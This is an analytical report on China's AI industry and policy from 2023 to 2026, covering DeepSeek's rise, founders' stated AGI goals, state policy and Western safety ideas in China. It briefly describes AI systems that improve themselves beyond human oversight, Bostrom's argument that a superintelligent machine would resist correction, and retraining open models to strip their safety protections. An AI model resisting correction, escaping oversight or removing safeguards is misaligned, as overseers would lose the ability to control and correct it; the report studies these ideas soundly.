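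Start-up rounds understate Chinese spending because large companies such as Alibaba pay for their own models. Chip shortages also limited what a start-up could do with more money. An analyst quoted by Outlook Business argued that DeepSeek had no reason to match American budgets when it could not buy the best American hardware. But in 2025, private funding was weak and the national AI fund had 60 billion yuan to spend. A government that thought the first country to build AGI would dominate the others could have closed some of the funding gap with the United States that year. China's government left DeepSeek to its founder's hedge fund and Moonshot to private investors.

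### Whether capital led the state

In 2023 Chinese investors mostly copied Silicon Valley. They funded imitations of OpenAI before the Politburo had mentioned general AI, and Alibaba even structured its deal like Microsoft's. Large state investments came a year or more later and tended to go to companies that had already succeeded. State investors' share of DeepSeek's funding rose only after private investors had valued the company at more than $50 billion.

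The state arguably deserves more credit. Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua group that had worked on Wudao, the publicly funded model of 2021. The Party's promise in December 2022 to support internet companies also signaled to investors that the crackdown was ending, and Alibaba might not have dared to make such visible purchases without it. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) lists policy support among the reasons so many of these companies gathered in Beijing.

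Those policies made investment safer, but investors chose large language models in early 2023 because of ChatGPT. The policies had been in place for some time or applied to every internet company, so they do not explain that choice. The safety community's only visible part in it was indirect, through its early support for OpenAI.

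## Chinese founders who set out to build AGI

On 11 April 2023 High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, announced that it was going into large models. Its stated aim was to "explore the essence of AGI" (Fortune, 2025). The Politburo first endorsed general AI seventeen days later, so Liang did not take the idea from that meeting. Other Chinese technology executives announced similar aims over the next three years, though they did not all mean the same thing.

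| Date | Speaker | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | "We're going to do AGI" |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng | "our destination is AGI" |
| February 2025 | Eddie Wu, Alibaba | "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI" |
| September 2025 | Eddie Wu | AI "will move toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence |
| June 2026 | Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "a long-term AGI organisation" in China |
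| July 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Two years' work on AI that can improve itself |

### Where the conviction came from

Liang gave his first public interview since founding High-Flyer to the journalist Lily Yu in May 2023. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), he had studied AI at Zhejiang University and was sure by 2008 that it would change the world. He said ChatGPT had shocked outsiders, but people in the field dated the new era from AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 recognised images with far fewer errors than its rivals. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 made it clear to him that progress would take a great deal of computing power.

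Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, spent about 200 million yuan on its first AI supercomputer, which had 1,100 graphics chips, and in 2021 put 1 billion yuan into a second with about 10,000. A business partner quoted by Fortune (2025) remembered Liang as "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted to train his own models but could say only that it would change the game, and admitted, "We didn't take him seriously."

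Liang gave the interview when AGI was already fashionable, and founders often remember their early decisions as more far-sighted than they were, so his chip purchases are better evidence than his memory of them. He told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and that he bought most of his out of curiosity about the limits of AI. He also said that he began hiring for DeepSeek at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. It therefore seems that he bought so many chips because of GPT-3 and started DeepSeek when he did because of ChatGPT.

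Fortune suggests that High-Flyer turned to AI partly to fit in with the state's priorities, after regulators had put pressure on funds like it and it had lost money. The pressure may well have made Liang more willing to look beyond trading in 2023, but it cannot explain why High-Flyer spent a billion yuan on hardware in 2021.

Tang Jie came to AGI through university research. At Tsinghua he had built a search system for scientific papers and their authors, and after GPT-3 appeared he led the team behind Wudao, the publicly funded model of 2021. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, had been one of his students. Yang went on to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where in 2019 he helped design Transformer-XL, a language model that could use much longer texts than earlier ones. Moonshot's Kimi chatbot later became popular for its ability to handle long texts. Yang's technical ideas came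 from his own research, but he too took OpenAI as an example. In early 2024 he told Tencent News that he wanted to combine OpenAI's technological idealism with ByteDance's business philosophy.

Yan Junjie, who left SenseTime to start MiniMax a year before ChatGPT came out, has pitched his company differently. Its slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", suggests a product that ordinary people use every day more than a scientific quest.

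Eddie Wu, one of Alibaba's founders, spoke publicly about pursuing AGI much later. In 2024 he was still talking about AI "taking over the digital world and transforming the physical one", according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). He named AGI as the company's main goal in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese AI look strong. The technology writer Afra says in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* that a wider change of mood began with DeepSeek's success.

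Afra also recalls that many founders had avoided grand statements since late 2020, when regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale after a speech by Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder. Some may have believed in AGI for years but thought it safer not to say so. The dates in the table show when it became acceptable or useful to talk about AGI, which may be later than when people started to believe in it.

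Baidu's Robin Li remained unconvinced for longer, although he had asked the state for a "China Brain" project in 2015. At a technology conference in Paris in May 2024, he said AGI was more than ten years away and that he worried AI was improving too slowly. That July, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that a foundation model without applications was worthless. Baidu had released a chatbot before most of its Chinese rivals, but it was losing ground to start-ups with better models, which gave Li a reason to direct attention to applications.

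### What they mean by AGI

Liang's idea of AGI is the closest to a scientific hypothesis. He told Yu that human thought might consist largely of language and that, if so, human-like intelligence could emerge from a language model. In a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, he said AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive "in our lifetimes". DeepSeek was betting on mathematics and code, on models that handle images and sound as well as text, and on language itself. He compared mathematics and code to Go because in all three a program can check its own answers and so teach itself.

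By July 2026 Liang had come to see learning as the main obstacle to AGI. This account comes from leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting with investors, which ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analyses. Companies train today's models on prepared data and then release them, whereas Liang wants models that keep acquiring knowledge. He admitted that his team did not yet know how to build one. The leaker is unknown, which calls for some caution, but Liang reportedly paused a funding round out of anger at the leak, which suggests the minutes were real.

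Wu gave the fullest definitions at Alibaba's annual conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. In the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, AGI is a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, and its purpose is to free people from 80% of routine work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond human cognition and can improve itself. He described three stages on the way there:

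- Models learn from what people have written. Wu considered this stage largely complete.
- Models act for people, using software and other tools to carry out tasks. He placed the industry here in 2025.
- Models improve themselves. They would need raw data from the physical world instead of human summaries of it, and they would have to build their own training systems and redesign themselves.

Wu illustrated the third stage with a car company whose managers plan next year's model from customer surveys, which are second-hand information. He thought an AI with access to all the data from the vehicles could design a far better car than any committee. He called the point at which AI surpasses people a "singularity", a term from Western writing about superintelligence, and promised cures, new materials and even interstellar travel.

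Afra describes the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence, and thinks Wu borrowed much of his language from Silicon Valley. Zhang (2025) reports that Wu described the same path to superintelligence that November at the government's internet conference in Wuzhen, so officials do not seem to have minded.

### Would the first to build it stay ahead?

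Liang wants to build AGI, but he appears not to think that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. He said in 2024 that the advantage a company gains by keeping its models secret is temporary, and that "OpenAI is not a god". In the leaked minutes he seems to assume that future systems, including AGI, will be open for anyone to use. He expected America to keep its lead in capability for now while China made AI cheap, as it had many manufactured goods.

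Liang does have patriotic feelings about the technology. He told Yu in the 2024 interview that China had to stop living off other countries' inventions and contribute its own, and in 2026 he used phrases such as "historic mission". He has hopes for China's standing in science and wants it to be free of American chips, but these hopes do not amount to a theory that AGI would let one country control the others.

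Wu predicted that perhaps only five or six cloud platforms in the world could run the most advanced AI, and he wanted Alibaba to own one of them. He was forecasting a lasting advantage for a few companies rather than a single winner. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, also expects room for several. He said in June 2026 that ChatGPT and Claude would not be the only "super-app", according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push*.

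Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, expresses the fear of permanent dominance most clearly. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip, and in September 2026 he predicted on his blog that AI would match him at this work within about a year. In passages that Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu imagines a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves, and asks what would happen if Anthropic controlled it "forever". He kept working because other companies would build the same systems with or without him.

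Liu worries about an American lead in AI and reasons like someone in a race. But he fears an American company more than a state, and his remedy is to make advanced AI cheap for everyone. His post spread widely in China. The day before it appeared, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

Chinese executives have an obvious reason to play down the value of coming first, since their companies are behind. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Liang has given something up by being open, though, because rivals can copy the models DeepSeek gives away.

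### Where safety arguments appear

Liang did not mention any safety thinker or any argument about losing control of AI in either interview. He talked about AlexNet, GPT-3, Nvidia and OpenAI's willingness to spend money before it had a product. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions only curiosity and leaves out safety, competition and the stakes for humanity, which are common themes in American laboratories' statements. The dangers of AGI did not come up in the four-hour investor meeting. If people who feared AGI had persuaded Liang of its importance, he would probably have mentioned them somewhere, though he might have read their warnings and ignored them.

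Wu asked how people would live with a machine more intelligent than themselves. He answered in one sentence, saying that Alibaba was optimistic, then described programmers who give an instruction at night and find the finished software in the morning. He pictured each person with the equivalent of 100 graphics chips working for them. He did not consider whether a system that redesigns itself would keep doing what people wanted.

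In May 2024 Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the voluntary safety commitments of the Seoul AI summit. Tang told his staff in July 2026 that the company would invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI systems reach their decisions, according to Mint. Zhipu made heavy losses in 2024 and may not find that much money, and it has not published a schedule for the spending. But the problem Tang described, that nobody can see why a model does what it does, is a central concern of Western safety researchers.

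Tang took up these concerns long after he had committed to large models, so they do not explain that commitment. If the safety community contributed to the founders' ambitions, it most likely did so indirectly again, through OpenAI. Liang and Yang took OpenAI as an example of how to build AGI but showed much less interest in its founders' worries about dangerous AI.

Afra notes that China has no public figure like Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who has warned for over two decades that AI could end humanity. Engineers at some leading Chinese laboratories told the *Wall Street Journal* that such a threat seemed distant because their own models were months behind. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the newspaper that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their systems are more advanced.

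### AI that improves itself

In 2026 Chinese laboratories began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does the research needed to build a better version of itself, and that version then does the same. If each round were faster than the last, AI might pass human ability very quickly. This is the usual route to superintelligence in the safety literature. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

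Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions echoed Good's phrase that September in the title of a paper, "The Last AI Built by Humans". The paper divides self-improvement into five levels. At the first, a system only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It then chooses the improvements itself, and later decides what information and experience it needs. At the fifth level, it improves its own methods of improvement. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a chatbot correcting one answer does not count as self-improvement, because the gain has to last and pass to the next system.

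The researchers' reasons were mostly practical. Automating research would shorten development, save on staff and computing, and could give a company an edge over its competitors. They asked for safeguards such as verified test environments, and gave no date for reaching the higher levels. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they accepted that automation might use more resources than it saved. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI producing ever better AI by itself was "nonsense", because the AI would also have to improve its hardware and test itself in the real world.

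MiniMax reported early in 2026 that its MiniMax 2.7 model could run training experiments, record what it learned and apply it in later ones. This is a limited form of self-improvement, because people still set up the process. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, went further in September, when it said about 60% of the net proceeds from its $5 billion fundraising would go to its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a wish for the next model itself to be "fully self-training". Z.ai's wording is looser and could describe software that trains models with little human help.

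*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang has since called self-improvement a critical path to AGI, while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight. Yao Shunyu sounds much less impressed, calling it "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. He could mean that it is an obvious next step or that it isn't mysterious, and either reading fits his other statements. In Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey*, a transcript of his talk that June, he compares current training methods to a universal hammer and says the hard part now is finding good problems to use it on.

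Anthropic may have encouraged this interest. In June it said its Mythos model was getting closer to self-improvement, and *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to catch up. Tang announced his two-year programme the following month. Because Anthropic had presented its progress partly as a warning, this looks more like an attention hazard than anything else the founders did. But the only evidence that Anthropic influenced them is the timing. Wu had made self-improvement the last stage of his plan nine months earlier, and any company short of researchers and chips has reason to automate its research.

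### AGI without superintelligence

In the American AI industry, an "AGI-pilled" person is someone who has become convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that experts long insisted that China's government and laboratories were not AGI-pilled. Jacquesthibs's more recent impression is that Chinese companies have become AGI-pilled, or already were, but are not yet "ASI-pilled", and he suspects that this affects how they see the risks.

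In his speech, Wu made superintelligence his company's goal fourteen months before jacquesthibs wrote, which seems to contradict jacquesthibs's claim. But the future Wu described is fairly ordinary, with people still giving the orders, companies still buying computing from Alibaba, and machines producing cures and cars. Liang expects AI to reach a stage of "self-iteration" and thinks it would then work out how to control robots. Neither concludes that such a system could escape control or give its owner power over everyone else, as safety researchers fear. If jacquesthibs means that Chinese founders have accepted the word "superintelligence" without that conclusion, the evidence supports him. Tang is a partial exception because he speaks of risks to oversight.

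### Belief and advantage

Talk of AGI also helps companies hire and raise money. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek attracted the best people because it worked on the hardest problems. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that by June 2026 DeepSeek wanted to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in AGI, and that Zhipu planned to fund its own pursuit of AGI through a share listing in mainland China.

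Liang's statements are the hardest to dismiss as marketing, because at first they put off venture funds. By the time investors gave him billions in 2026, he had been saying much the same thing for three years.

Wu had more to gain immediately. Fortune (2025) reports that Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 11% on the day he named AGI as the company's first goal, though investors were also reacting to better sales. *Alibaba's Core Businesses Reignite Growth as AI Strategy Delivers Strong Results*, published on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, prominently displays his remark to investors that the AI industry would very likely become the world's largest if AGI arrived. ChinaTalk's editor, introducing Afra's essay, thought Wu sounded sincere but that the share price and the cloud business probably did more to explain his talk of AGI. Alibaba's huge spending on data centres does not show which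 motive mattered more, because it would make sense even if the company's cloud customers wanted only ordinary chatbots.

Afra spent five weeks among Chinese AI start-ups in the summer of 2025 and found a "faith gap": people talked about AGI constantly without believing in it. Beijing even had an AGI Bar. Tang, at least, has sometimes said things that could have hurt his company, Zhipu. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* notes that Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted AGI-Next, the January 2026 summit at which Lin gave his odds, two days after Zhipu listed in Hong Kong. Although Zhipu had new shareholders to impress, Tang warned at the summit that the gap with the United States might be widening.

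## DeepSeek and the leadership, 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model around noon on 20 January 2025, and that afternoon its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in Beijing. By the end of August, Xi Jinping had met leading entrepreneurs, held the Politburo's first study session on AI in more than six years and visited a centre for AI start-ups in Shanghai. The State Council had also issued a plan to spread AI through the economy. Some of this was under way before R1 existed, though many accounts credit DeepSeek with all of it.

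### What V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek had released V3, the language model that R1 was built on, in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claims results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models then available.

R1 could also reason, meaning that it worked through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI had previewed the first well-known model of this kind, o1, four months earlier, but had kept its method secret. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explained DeepSeek's method. In the first experiment, DeepSeek gave V3's base model no worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked which were right. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training then made high-scoring answers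 more likely. If four of the 16 were right and each received a reward of one, a right answer scored about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If 12 were right, a right answer scored only about +0.6, so the model learned most from rare successes on hard questions.

During this training, the experimental model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its work and wrote "wait" much more often. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above o1's 79.2%, but on a test of factual knowledge it scored 30% to o1's 47%. The o1 scores were OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek's researchers had trouble using o1 from mainland China.

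The most widely quoted number was V3's training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure is believable for that one training run. V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each chip would have averaged some 340 trillion a second, less than a fifth of an H800's top speed. But DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and chip rental does not cover researchers' salaries either. Geopolitechs called the sum "merely the tip of the iceberg". According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, estimates of V3's real cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The $294,000 is the additional cost of turning V3 into R1, a figure DeepSeek did not publish until September 2025.

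DeepSeek also benefited from other companies' spending. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

Reports often compared the $5.6 million with a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2023 that training his company's models had cost "much more" than $100 million. He gave no breakdown, so the two figures may not cover the same things. DeepSeek was efficient, but less so than the comparison suggests.

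### A company outside the state's plans

US officials had reason to be surprised by R1, because US export controls were supposed to keep China from building models this good. Investors were surprised too, and a week after R1's release they sold shares in Nvidia and other technology companies, afraid that cheap models would reduce demand for expensive chips.

Beijing had not expected this company to lead either. The science ministry had picked established companies for its "national team" in 2017, and the cities that invested in large-model start-ups had chosen others, such as Zhipu and Baichuan. Liang financed DeepSeek with profits from his hedge fund. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* describes the company as having "flown under the radar domestically". Singer and Sheehan write that the leaders were "seemingly surprised", though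 no leader has said so in public.

The premier's staff, at least, had noticed DeepSeek before the stock market reacted to it. They most likely invited Liang because of V3, which had come out less than a month before the meeting. R1 came out only a few hours before the meeting, too late to have prompted the invitation.

### Liang's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi

The premier holds a meeting like this each January to hear comments on his draft work report. Nine guests spoke in 2025, among them a banker, a hospital director, a specialist in ancient books and an Olympic gymnast. Liang was the only one from a company that develops large AI models. State television's summary, which Geopolitechs translated, covers budgets, growth and innovation in general terms and does not mention AI.

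Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, attended the premier's meeting in January 2026 and calls him only the second guest from an AI company, after Liang. But ChinaTalk notes that Baidu's Robin Li went to a similar meeting in January 2024, when Baidu already had a chatbot. The premier heard from someone in the industry three years running, starting a year before R1. Liang's invitation is good evidence that officials had noticed DeepSeek, but weak evidence that they were paying more attention to AI.

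Xi's symposium on 17 February was the first of its kind since November 2018, according to Caixin Global (2025). Its subject was private business as a whole. The six executives who spoke were from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming company New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to Fortune (2025). Liang attended but did not speak.

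Liang's presence in the audience is weak evidence that the government had made AI a core part of national strategy, though RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, takes it as proof. The government had been calling AI strategic since 2017, and the slow economy was reason enough for Xi to reassure private companies. Most attention went to Alibaba's Jack Ma, who had largely disappeared from public life after the failure of Ant Group's share sale. Analysts called the symposium a symbolic end to the crackdown on technology companies, but Fortune points out that officials had stopped the crackdown years earlier.

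### Adoption and controls

Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to use DeepSeek's models in the first months of 2025. Singer and Sheehan report that doctors consulted the models on treatment plans and officials used them to search for missing people. Adoption was easier because the models were free to download. Provinces could run R1 on their own computers and adapt it to local needs, though none could afford to train a leading model of its own. Liaoning, a north-eastern province with a lot of heavy industry, set a target of a 100 billion yuan AI industry by 2027.

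Singer and Sheehan compare the rush to the one after the 2017 plan, when the same kinds of organisation hurried to buy AI to show they could advance the leadership's priorities. Many of the governments involved were deeply in debt. The number of projects is therefore a better measure of political pressure than of how useful officials found the models.

The state also reportedly began to guard DeepSeek. Authorities in Zhejiang, its home province, screened investors before they could meet its managers and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. Leading AI researchers elsewhere were told to avoid travelling to the United States. Singer and Sheehan repeat these claims from press reports, and the government has not confirmed them.

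Their theory is that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong. They see early signs of this in its treatment of DeepSeek and in new rules of March 2025 that require labels on AI-generated content. The labelling rules are weak evidence, because the internet regulator, the CAC, had published a draft in September 2024, four months before R1. The restrictions on DeepSeek's staff fit the theory better, but a government that felt behind would also have good reason to protect the one company that had nearly caught up.

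### The Politburo's session of 25 April

The Politburo's second study session on AI is the best evidence that AI had become a higher priority for Xi himself. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who had worked on AI 2.0 and argued in 2017 that machines could never completely replace people. The official readout again leaves out the lecture and reports Xi's speech. Xi said that China's overall strength in AI had leapt forward but it still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and he told officials to face up to the gap and redouble their efforts. He wanted them to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, and to prioritize practical applications.

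Xi also called for a "new whole-nation system", a phrase that recalls how China built its first nuclear weapons and satellites. He had used it for years about chips and other technologies that China had to import, and in this speech he used it alongside the familiar demand for self-reliance. The phrase does not by itself show that he wanted a crash programme for AGI.

He warned about AI more strongly than in 2018, when he had asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks. He now said that AI was bringing unprecedented risks and challenges, and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and Sheehan count this among the signs of rising concern about the most advanced models. The readout doesn't specify the risks, so he may equally have meant fraud, unemployment or political unrest.

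A few days later Xi toured the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center, where companies that build large models share a site with companies that use them. ECNS reports that he called AI "a young cause, and a cause for young people". A deputy general manager of the centre told the state news site that the visit had confirmed the centre's pace and direction. The head of a robot company elsewhere said that measures such as subsidised computing power let companies be bold.

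### Whether DeepSeek changed Beijing's mind

The government made several important decisions about AI before DeepSeek released R1. The premier announced AI Plus in March 2024, and the central government set up its national AI fund a few days before the release. China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* describes how officials presented the campaign again in March 2025. By then they could point to DeepSeek's fame abroad as a success for the policy, and to Unitree's robots, which had danced on the national New Year television show.

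Other events could also have prompted the April session. That month the United States sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods and began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Chinese officials were also preparing the next five-year plan. Xi's emphasis on chips and self-reliance is at least as direct a response to these pressures as to DeepSeek's success.

Singer and Sheehan think the main change was in confidence. On their account, Chinese leaders spent 2023 and 2024 trying to catch up with ChatGPT and came to believe in early 2025 that they largely had. Xi's tour of a model centre supports this, since he would hardly have gone there in front of cameras if he had thought Chinese models were an embarrassment. His remarks to the Politburo support it only partly, because he praised China's progress but then told his colleagues to face up to the gap.

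The government's practical aim had changed since 2023, when it needed someone in China to build a good general model. Once several companies had done so and were giving their models away, it could turn to getting people to use them. None of the leaders' public statements from these months suggests that DeepSeek had persuaded them AGI was near, even though Liang had been saying for almost two years that AGI was his goal.

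### The AI Plus policy of August 2025

The State Council adopted its opinions on AI Plus on 21 August and published them five days later. Until then, Singer and Sheehan had considered the campaign more of a "policy meme" than a policy, because it gave no ministry a particular job. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) lists the document's six areas as science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

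| By | Aim |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI well established in all six areas; more than 70% adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents |
| 2030 | More than 90% adoption of the same devices and agents |
| 2035 | A new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" |

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a trip. Headlines abroad described the second target as AI in 90% of the economy, which is a much larger claim. The official rate covers devices as well as agents, so ordinary sales of new phones and cars with AI features could achieve much of the target. It is also unclear how officials will measure the rate.

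Chinese AI targets have been easy to beat before. ECNS quotes the industry ministry's estimate that the core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the 2017 plan's target for that year and more than its target for 2030. Officials may now count more companies as part of the industry, however.

The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, sees AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 plan. Both set national target dates and leave most of the work to others. In 2017 the government wanted China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation, but the numerical targets of 2025 are for how many people use the technology.

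### The case for diffusion

Many analysts think Beijing mainly wants diffusion, the spread of AI through ordinary work and life. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) describes China as pursuing this with a method it has used before. The central government signals what it wants, local governments and investors supply the money, many projects fail, and the successful ones help the economy grow. Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign, worked this way when mobile payments and online shopping spread.

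The documents on this side are the most recent and carry the most authority. They include the AI Plus opinions, the premier's work reports and Xi's April instruction to prioritize applications. Under a later policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, officials are to select 1,000 companies as models for others. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese industrial policy who writes the newsletter High Capacity, also takes this side, reading *tongyong rengong zhineng* in official documents in its modest sense.

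Officials' worries also fit this reading, since they are the worries of people who expect AI to be everywhere. Singer notes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the AI Plus policy requires assessments of its effect on employment. He mentions a rumour that the economic planning commission, the NDRC, has ordered a large labour market study, and reports that technical experts advising the government are discussing emotional dependence on AI companions. However, the same experts have discussed whether freely available models could help a beginner make a biological weapon, so their concerns are not limited to AI's use in the economy.

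Singer doubted that the policy would work. Venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups had fallen to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade, and he argued that AI needs investors who are willing to wait, because a hospital may take years to fit a model to its routines. Investors returned sooner than he expected, putting billions into DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026. But they were funding the models, and hospitals still have to find the money to adapt them.

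### The case for a state effort toward AGI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, the CSET researchers who found that Chinese scientists use *tongyong rengong zhineng* and "AGI" interchangeably, believe that the state is seriously pursuing AGI. They rely more on scientific papers, institutes and local programmes than on leaders' speeches. The 2017 plan asked for theories of general AI, Beijing's city government funds an institute devoted to it, and the Politburo endorsed general AI in 2023. In January 2025 Hannas, Chang and a colleague published a study of Wuhan, where laboratories and companies were putting AI into factories and city services so that it could learn from the physical world. They regard this as a deliberate route to AGI, different from the American approach of building ever larger language models.

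The Party's proposals for the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 list brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, among the industries of the future, according to ECNS. This gives some further support to Hannas and Chang, who have long argued that Chinese scientists hope to reach general intelligence through such fields. But the same list includes hydrogen, nuclear fusion and 6G networks, and robots are also a large export industry.

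The two sides disagree partly because they are looking at different people. Scientists in state institutes can sincerely pursue AGI with public money while the leaders who approve the budget are thinking about productivity. Hannas and Chang have better evidence about the scientists, and the analysts of diffusion have better evidence about the leaders. The leaders matter more to the danger of a race, because only they could turn scattered research programmes into a national emergency effort.

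### Signs that would separate the two

| | If leaders were racing to AGI | If leaders mainly wanted diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Most of the best chips go to one or two laboratories | Chips and subsidies go to many companies and regions |
| Secrecy | The strongest models and methods stay unpublished | Companies keep giving models away |
| Command | One office with its own budget directs the research | Ministries and provinces follow general guidelines |

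Computing power is the clearest of the three signs, and so far it points to diffusion. The AI fund supports the whole supply chain, and local governments subsidize computing for small companies. Singer and Sheehan reported in July 2025 that a chip shortage might be delaying DeepSeek's next model. A state in a hurry could have ordered Alibaba or Tencent to lend DeepSeek chips. The sign is less useful if Hannas and Chang are right about the route, because research on robots or the brain might need far fewer chips than a large language model.

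The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Passport controls are consistent with a strategic programme. Yet DeepSeek's researchers published their training method in the journal *Nature* that September. By then, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from one website alone, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The *Nature* paper warned that users could retrain a public model to remove its safety protections. The State Council had already promoted open-source AI in its August policy. Leaders who thought such models could decide the contest with America would probably have stopped the downloads. It would be a serious sign of change if DeepSeek and Alibaba both began to withhold their best models on official orders.

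The central government shows little sign of directing AI development by command. Under AI Plus, ministries, provinces and companies do the work, and Liang kept control of DeepSeek even after state investors bought shares in 2026. Xi's "whole-nation system" is the main evidence for central command, but no public budget or office for AGI has followed.

All three signs depend on what outsiders can see, and the armed forces could be running a project that nobody has reported. A large project that used language models would be hard to hide, since it would need many of the same engineers and chips that Chinese companies already struggle to find.

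## Western AI safety arguments in China since 2014

Chinese officials could read the main argument for fearing AI in their own language more than a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in English in July 2014, and CITIC Press, part of a state-owned conglomerate, published a Chinese edition in early 2015. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people would probably seek resources and resist correction, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. He also thought the first such machine might give itself or its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else.

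In March 2015, Baidu's Robin Li interviewed Bill Gates and Elon Musk on stage at the Boao Forum, a yearly gathering of politicians and executives on the Chinese island of Hainan. Li asked about Musk's fear of AI, Musk compared AI to nuclear energy, which is easier to release than to contain, and Gates recommended Bostrom's book. Li had made his "China Brain" proposal about three weeks earlier, so the conversation cannot have inspired it.

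### Early contacts, 2015–2019

Few people could have carried these ideas from Western researchers to the officials who wrote the 2017 plan. More than 150 people attended the January 2017 conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, and Ding found that only one, Andrew Ng of Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution. Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Future of Life Institute, the American charity behind the conference, had also funded 37 researchers to study AI safety, none of them in China. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its open letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Officials could still have read Bostrom without any such contact.

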